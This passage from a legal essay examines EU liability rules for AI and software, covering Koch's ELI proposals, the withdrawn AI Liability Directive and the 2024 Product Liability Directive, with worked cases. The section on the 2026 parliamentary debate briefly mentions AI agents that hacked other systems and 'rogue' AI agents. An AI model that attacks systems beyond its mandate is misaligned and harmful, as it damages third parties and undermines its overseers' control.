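| Eased proof of causation | A negligent breach, and circumstances that justify easing proof | That its breach did not cause the miss |
| Reversed burden on fault | That the missed tumour harmed him | That it took the required care |

Most of these rules do not help with the medical question of whether treatment nine months earlier would have made a difference, which cannot be determined from software logs. German law helps some patients by presuming that a grave treatment error caused the deterioration if the error was generally capable of causing it.

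### A presumed breach of duty

In the 2022 ELI response, Koch and colleagues suggested a rebuttable presumption that the person responsible for an AI system breached an objective duty of care. They proposed this as a middle way between always requiring victims to prove blameworthy human conduct, which may leave them without an effective claim, and holding every operator strictly liable however harmless the system, which goes too far.

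They gave three reasons for the presumption. Even when someone has neglected a system's programming, monitoring or safeguards, victims often cannot look inside it to find the specific omission. Designers and producers are also better placed to avoid the risk, and the presumption would encourage them to build safer systems that can explain what went wrong. Finally, the standard would keep up with technology, because defendants would have to show that they did everything reasonably expected of them given current knowledge.

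Koch and colleagues compared this with liability for animals. A dog may bite because of many small training mistakes that the victim cannot identify, and it may also act unpredictably on its own. Many European legal systems therefore presume that the keeper was careless unless the keeper proves otherwise. Koch and colleagues added that this proof should be harder for more dangerous animals. France is stricter and excuses the keeper only if the victim was significantly at fault or a third party triggered the harm.

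The comparison works less well when different people train and use a system. A dog's keeper has often trained it, but the hospital in the tumour case bought a system that somebody else had trained. The hospital can prove that it installed updates and checked results, but not that the developer chose suitable training data. If this rebuts the presumption, the patient has to turn to the developer, who may be able to rebut it too. The presumption would spare the patient the search for a specific mistake, but it would not guarantee compensation.

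Koch and colleagues did not want to shift the burden of proving fault for every AI system. They supported the expert group's condition that proof must be disproportionately difficult. They were even more cautious about causation, warning that shifting the burden of proof often decides the case because both sides struggle to establish the facts. For example, if neither an injured patient nor the hospital can reconstruct what happened, whoever bears the burden loses. They suggested considering milder measures, such as a duty to keep logs and disclose them. Lawmakers could also define duties of care in advance, so that victims would know what to look for.

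### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, the aim was to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other technologies. This matched the concern for equal treatment in the ELI publication. But the Commission was more critical of national law than the expert group had been. It considered fault-based rules "not suited to handling liability claims" over AI, as quoted in Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive*.

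Under the proposal, courts could order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose relevant evidence. If a defendant refused to comply in a damages claim, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. Courts could also presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one. To rely on this second presumption, victims would generally have to establish the fault, show that it had probably influenced the output, and prove that the output had led to the damage. Defendants could rebut both presumptions. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* notes that the directive would have set only minimum rules and left other decisive questions to national law.

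Koch and colleagues had suggested presuming the breach and being careful with causation. The Commission did nearly the reverse. It presumed causation but usually left victims to prove the breach. However, its presumption covered only the link between the fault and the AI system's output, so it was narrower than the full reversal of the burden of proof they had warned about. Its disclosure rules were also close to the milder measures they preferred.

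The proposal would have done little for the patient. Its presumption of a breach applied to defendants who withheld evidence they had, so it would not clearly have covered logs that the hospital never kept. The expert group's twenty-second finding does cover logs that were never kept. The patient would still have had to prove a negligent breach before the court could presume that it had caused the miss. The Commission also did not intend the directive to cover cases in which an AI system only advised a human, such as a radiologist, who then made the harmful decision.

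Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, questioned in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2023) whether a second directive was needed alongside the new product liability rules at that stage of technological development. His doubt is most persuasive where a defective product caused the harm. If the hospital carelessly used a product that wasn't defective, the patient still needs a claim based on fault, although national law might provide an adequate one without a directive.

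### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The official reason, in its *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), was "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider another proposal or a different approach. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), on 6 October.

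Politics may have contributed. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, however, records that Poland wanted to continue work on the proposal while it chaired the Council, which represents the national governments, in the first half of 2025.

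Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave another reason, which was that Member States would have applied the directive in different ways (Euronews, 2025). This is a fair criticism of minimum rules, but national laws are even freer to differ without the directive.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the withdrawal. At a committee hearing in April 2025, covered by Euronews (2025), the German conservative Axel Voss argued that a single digital market needed liability rules. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, replied that product liability and national tort law already gave consumers enough ways to claim. On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

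The dispute returned in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had hacked other systems in several incidents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council". He pointed to the AI Act and the 2024 Product Liability Directive as partial alternatives. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) also reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, objected that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims.

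The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), dated 4 November, mentions "rogue artificial intelligence agents" among the past year's threats. Its chapter on competitiveness promises support for industrial AI but no liability rules.

Koch does not appear to have commented publicly on the withdrawal. The 2022 ELI response gives some support to Síkela's point about the AI Act, since Koch and colleagues expected that defining proper conduct more precisely in law would reduce the need to change fault liability. But parts of the AI Act are not yet in force, as Stanciuc notes, and whether breaking the Act's rules makes a victim's case easier to prove still depends on national law.

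## Product liability for software and AI

The patient whose tumour the hospital's software missed may also be able to sue the company that produced the software under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which Commissioner Síkela named as a partial alternative to the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. His claim would depend on whether the software was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. Under the 1985 directive, the company could have argued that software is not a product.

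### How a claim runs under the 1985 directive

Suppose a toaster catches fire and destroys a kitchen. The owner has to prove that the toaster was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not which part failed or what went wrong in the factory. She can sue the producer of the toaster or of a defective part, or a company that sold the toaster under its own brand. If the producer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. The shop is liable only if it fails to name its supplier or one of these companies.

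The producer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the toaster into circulation. It can also use the development risk defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at that time. The owner has three years to sue once she knows of the damage, the defect and the producer. Her claim expires in any case ten years after the producer put that toaster into circulation.

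Software fits this scheme badly. The 1985 directive covers "movables" and electricity, and most scholars concluded that a product had to be tangible, as Koch explains in his chapter *Produkthaftung im digitalen Zeitalter* (2025), in *Recht der Digitalisierung II*. The Commission declared in the late 1980s that the directive applied to software, but software then came on disks, and the disk was the product. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, points out that this argument no longer worked once people began to download programs. Software inside a machine causes less difficulty, because it can make the whole machine defective. Even in that case, it was unclear whether the victim could sue the software's developer directly, as Koch and colleagues noted in the 2022 ELI response.

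If the producer of a robot lawnmower sends out a faulty update two years after the sale, the producer can argue that the mower was safe when it left the factory. Koch considers it sensible to judge safety at the fixed moment of "putting into circulation" for goods that producers could no longer influence after delivery, but a producer that keeps changing the software still controls the mower's safety.

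### The expert group's findings on producers

The thirteenth finding of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies was that producers should be strictly liable for defective products and components, whether tangible or digital. The fourteenth would extend this liability to defects that appear after the sale, as long as the producer still controls the updates. It would also rule out the development risk defence, so the producer would pay even for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

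Under the fifteenth finding, once the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm, the producer should have to disprove a defect if it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive to establish the expected level of safety or the failure to reach it. The ELI response illustrates the difficulty. A lawnmower obviously should not cut off parts of its user's body, but it is much less obvious what people may expect of an algorithm. A program that reads lung scans will miss some tumours, and somebody has to determine how many it can miss before it counts as defective.

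Besides designing products with the operators' duties in mind, producers would have to keep monitoring them after the sale under the seventeenth finding.

The group also made a proposal for products that several companies supply together. Suppose a smart fire alarm combines one company's sensor, another's app and a third's cloud service. The alarm stays silent during a fire, and the evidence shows that one of the three elements was defective, but not which one. Under the twenty-ninth finding, the victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies if they cooperated on a contractual or similar basis and their elements formed a "commercial and technological unit". Under the thirtieth, courts deciding whether elements form such a unit should consider joint marketing, how far the elements depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive their combination is.

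The thirty-first finding covers what a defendant who has paid the victim can recover from the others. Suppose an electrician who carelessly installed the alarm pays the victim €100,000, although his share is only 40%. Normally he could recover from each of the three companies only its own share, perhaps €20,000. Because the companies form a unit, he could demand the whole €60,000 from any one of them. This protects him if one company is insolvent, and he does not have to find out how the companies divide responsibility for a system he did not build.

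The group was more cautious about destroyed data. Its thirty-second finding would allow liability if a contract provides for it, if someone interfered with a property right in the storage medium or with another interest that national law protects as property, if the conduct broke a criminal law or another rule meant to prevent such damage, or if someone intended the harm.

### A smart watch and another company's app

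The 2022 ELI response took an example from EU sales law, a smart watch that works only with an app on the owner's phone. The app may come from another company. Suppose the watch is meant to warn its wearer of dangerous heart rhythms. It measures her pulse correctly, but a flaw in the app blocks the warning, and she collapses and breaks her hip.

Under the 1985 directive, the watchmaker could argue that the watch itself had no defect, and the developer could argue that its app was not a product. Koch and colleagues wanted the wearer to be able to sue the watchmaker alone if the app was essential to the watch's primary functions. The watchmaker could then recover the money from the developer, with whom it would usually have a contract.

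They also recommended treating software, including AI systems, as a product in its own right. The same would apply to software as a service, which users run online instead of installing. Its provider has much the same control over the program as a developer who sends out regular updates, and users expect the same safety. The response also proposed adding the backend operator, who keeps supplying updates and support, to the list of liable persons.

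Koch and colleagues stopped short of extending product liability to raw data, such as the map data in a navigation system. They considered it highly disputed whether wrong information alone should lead to such liability, and noted that users can often rely on a contract with the provider. But faulty data can also make a good product malfunction. If an app compares a user's pulse with values from an outside medical database, the user could hardly prove that those values were correct. They therefore proposed that the producer should have to prove that outside data caused the harm and that nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter them out.

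Because this is a defence, the wearer does not have to rule out faulty data herself. But if the watchmaker proves it, she has no product liability claim against anyone, since the database is not a product. She then has to rely on a contract or prove someone's fault.

Finally, Koch and colleagues called for an end to the ten-year cut-off. Their main examples were medicines whose side effects appear decades later, and they cited a 2014 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a similar Swiss time limit violated the right to a fair trial. If legislators insisted on keeping the ten-year limit for property damage, Koch and colleagues wanted it to become an ordinary limitation period, which bars a claim without extinguishing it.

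### From stalemate to a new directive

The expert group's other half, the Product Liability Formation, included representatives of Member States and interest groups. According to Koch, it never produced a report because its members could not agree on what to do. At most, they might have produced guidance of doubtful legal relevance, which one member called an "idiots' guide to the Directive".

The ELI went further and drafted a complete revised directive in 2022, on the initiative of its scientific director, Christiane Wendehorst. The draft appeared shortly before the Commission published its own proposal on 28 September 2022, and the ELI responded to that proposal on 9 December. European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission’s Proposal* (2022) names Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti as leaders of the team, with Wendehorst as chair. The team based its feedback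 mainly on the ELI draft, welcomed the Commission's plans and suggested improvements. Koch later cited the feedback among the criticisms of the development risk defence.

Parliament and the Council agreed on a text within about fifteen months and adopted it on 23 October 2024, whereas the 1985 directive had taken roughly a decade. Wagner found it hard to explain why industry so easily gave up hard-won concessions, including the option for Member States to cap producers' liability. He suspected that European trade associations had little reason to fight because so many consumer goods now come from China and other countries outside the EU.

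The table compares the directive with the two joint documents that Koch helped to write.

| | The 2019 report | The 2022 ELI response | The 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Products may be digital | Software, AI systems and software as a service are products | Software is a product however the producer supplies it, except non-commercial open-source software |
| Outside data | No finding | Raw data are not a product; new defence for faulty data | Information is not a product, but some data services count as components; no separate defence |
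| Updates | Liability while the producer controls updates | Producer must rule out a defect at the sale and at the latest update | Liability for defects under the producer's control, including missing safety updates |
| Development risk defence | Abolish | If kept, specify the relevant knowledge | Kept; Member States may exclude it under certain conditions |
| Disclosure | Missing or withheld logs create a presumption | Disclosure of logs as a milder alternative to reversing the burden of proof | Courts can order either side to disclose; a defendant's refusal creates a presumption of defect |
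| Proof | Producer disproves the defect if proof is disproportionately difficult | Caution about reversing the burden; proof that a whole unit was defective is enough | Rebuttable presumptions of defect, causation or both |
| Data loss | Liability in four situations | Covered | Covered unless the data serve professional purposes |
| Time limits | No finding | Abolish the ten-year cut-off | Three years from knowledge; ten years from the product's release, or 25 for latent injuries |

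### The watch under the 2024 directive

Recital 13 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (*Produkthaftungsrichtlinie* in the German text) confirms that products may be tangible or intangible. The wearer can therefore sue the app's developer as the producer of a defective product. She can also sue the watchmaker if it supplied or authorised the connection between the app and the watch.

The test in the 2022 response was whether the app was essential, whereas the test in the directive is who controlled the connection. Wagner sums up the directive's principle as "No control, no liability". If the watchmaker tells buyers to install the app, both tests lead to the same result. If the wearer connects an app that the watchmaker never approved, the watchmaker is not liable for the app's defects.

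The directive also covers "related services", digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as a live supply of traffic data to a navigation system. This goes further than Koch and colleagues had recommended. But information as such is still not a product, and Koch expects disputes over the line between the two. For example, a navigation system calculates a route from map data, and it is unclear whether the maps are part of the service or mere content.

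The new rules on evidence may help the wearer more than the wider definition of a product. Once she has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the developer or the watchmaker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if she proves that the product broke mandatory safety rules, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

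A further presumption applies if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. The victim then only has to show that a defect, its causal role or both are likely. Koch describes this as filling the gap between what the victim has proved and what the court normally requires. That gap is wide in countries that demand near certainty, but the presumption may add little where courts already accept a probability above 50%.

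Koch doubts that the new rules solve the problem of several interacting products. His example is an app that compares photos of skin changes with a database to detect cancer. If the app wrongly reports that a spot is harmless, its developer can argue that the phone's camera delivered a bad picture, and the developer neither made the phone nor controls it. Koch expects the rules on evidence to help the victim only slightly. The data defence proposed in 2022 would have helped more if a photo counts as outside data, because the developer would have had to prove both that the picture was bad and that the app could not be expected to reject it.

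### How new is the new directive?

Koch and Wagner both published articles on the reform in August 2024 in the *Journal of European Tort Law* (volume 15, issue 2). Koch's is titled "Product Liability on the Way to the Digital Age". In his 2025 chapter, Koch judges that the directive replaces the old text entirely but keeps much of its wording and most of its concepts, despite some significant changes. Wagner calls it "nothing less than a complete overhaul" and praises the coherent idea that liability should follow control. He thinks the Commission was right to reform producers' liability instead of creating a new liability for operators, because automation shifts control from users to producers.

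They agree on how far the rules on updates reach. A producer that fails to supply a necessary safety update can no longer object that the product was safe when sold. Wagner considers this an implied duty to provide updates, even though under recital 51 there is no such duty. Victims can claim damages for a missing update but cannot use the directive to demand the update itself. The directive also leaves out most of the monitoring duties that the expert group wanted, so victims whose claims rest on a failure to monitor must still use national law.

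Koch regrets that the development risk defence survived. The defence matters especially for AI, because a self-learning system may fail in a way nobody could have discovered beforehand. Under the 2024 directive, the defence depends on what people could have discovered while the producer still controlled the product, not just at its release. The victim still bears the loss if the defect was undiscoverable throughout that time. This is the legislature's clearest departure from the 2019 report.

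Wagner adds that liability for defective products is less strict than it sounds. A single toaster that differs from the producer's own specifications is clearly defective. But most important cases concern the design of a whole series, and he argues that courts must then compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Courts ask much the same question when they examine negligence. The patient with the missed tumour would not have to show who made a mistake, but he might have to argue that better software was feasible at a reasonable cost. The French Cour de cassation has rejected such weighing for medicines, so the test may differ between countries.

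### Whose property counts?

Wagner's main objection is to the 2024 directive's exclusion of commercial property. If faulty software makes a bakery's oven overheat, the baker can claim for her burns under the directive, just as a consumer can, but the bakery still has to rely on national law to claim for damage to its equipment. Wagner sees no good reason to discriminate against business property, and argues that the exclusion preserves two parallel systems of product liability. His objection is especially relevant to AI-controlled machinery, much of which is used in factories and warehouses.

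The 2022 response had also called the limitation to private property outdated, but mainly because people increasingly use the same things for work and at home. The directive solves that problem for physical objects by excluding only those used exclusively for professional purposes, but it does not do the same for data. If a defective program destroys a laptop used for both work and private purposes, the directive covers the laptop but not a file on it that was also used for both. Koch considers this regrettable.

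Wagner expects little from the directive's protection of private data. An owner with a backup loses hardly anything. Losing family photos for good is not a financial loss, so in his view the directive does not cover it. Koch reads the directive as covering such non-financial loss too, but only if national law compensates it in other cases. His reading fits Article 6(2) better, because that provision covers non-material losses resulting from any of the listed types of damage, and data loss is one of them.

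Koch also criticises the exclusion of damage that a defective component causes to the product it was built into, which Wagner's discussion of digital products does not take up. If a new car crashes because of defective tyres, its owner cannot claim for the damage to the car, even from the tyre producer. If the owner had bought the same tyres separately, the tyre producer would have to pay. Because software now counts as a component, the exclusion can also apply when a faulty braking program installed by the carmaker damages the car.

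The directive does not deal specifically with refurbished products either. In 2022 Koch and his co-authors wanted to treat refurbishers as producers. Koch notes that a refurbisher restores a product instead of substantially modifying it, so the directive's rule on modified products does not fit.

The legislature made only part of the change to time limits that the 2022 response had requested. Member States may now turn the ten-year cut-off into an ordinary limitation period, and victims of latent injuries have 25 years to claim. But Koch points out that only a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, and an ordinary update does not count as one. If a producer releases a car in 2027 and a faulty update of this kind causes a crash in 2038, the driver's claim is normally too late.

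### National laws and older products

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to adapt their laws. The German government's bill dates from 17 December 2025, according to the DIHK, the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce. The bill would replace the 1989 product liability act and, according to the text published by the Bundestag, cover software and AI systems however producers supply them. The DIHK accepted the need for reform but feared for companies' trade secrets because the bill provided no confidential court procedure for examining them. It also objected to covering digital construction files from outside any business activity and to allowing collective product liability claims.

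Judging by Koch's description, Austria has to change at least two features of its product liability act. The act limits products to tangible things, which would exclude software. It also denies businesses compensation for property they use predominantly for work, although the 2024 directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. Koch thinks the Austrian rule probably fell short even of the 1985 directive. He sees no need for a special three-year limit, because general Austrian law already provides one.

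Victims will have to deal with both regimes for years, because the 1985 directive continues to govern products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Neuregelung der EU Produkthaftung*, 2024). If the hospital's software was on the market before then, the patient still faces the old question of whether it is a product.
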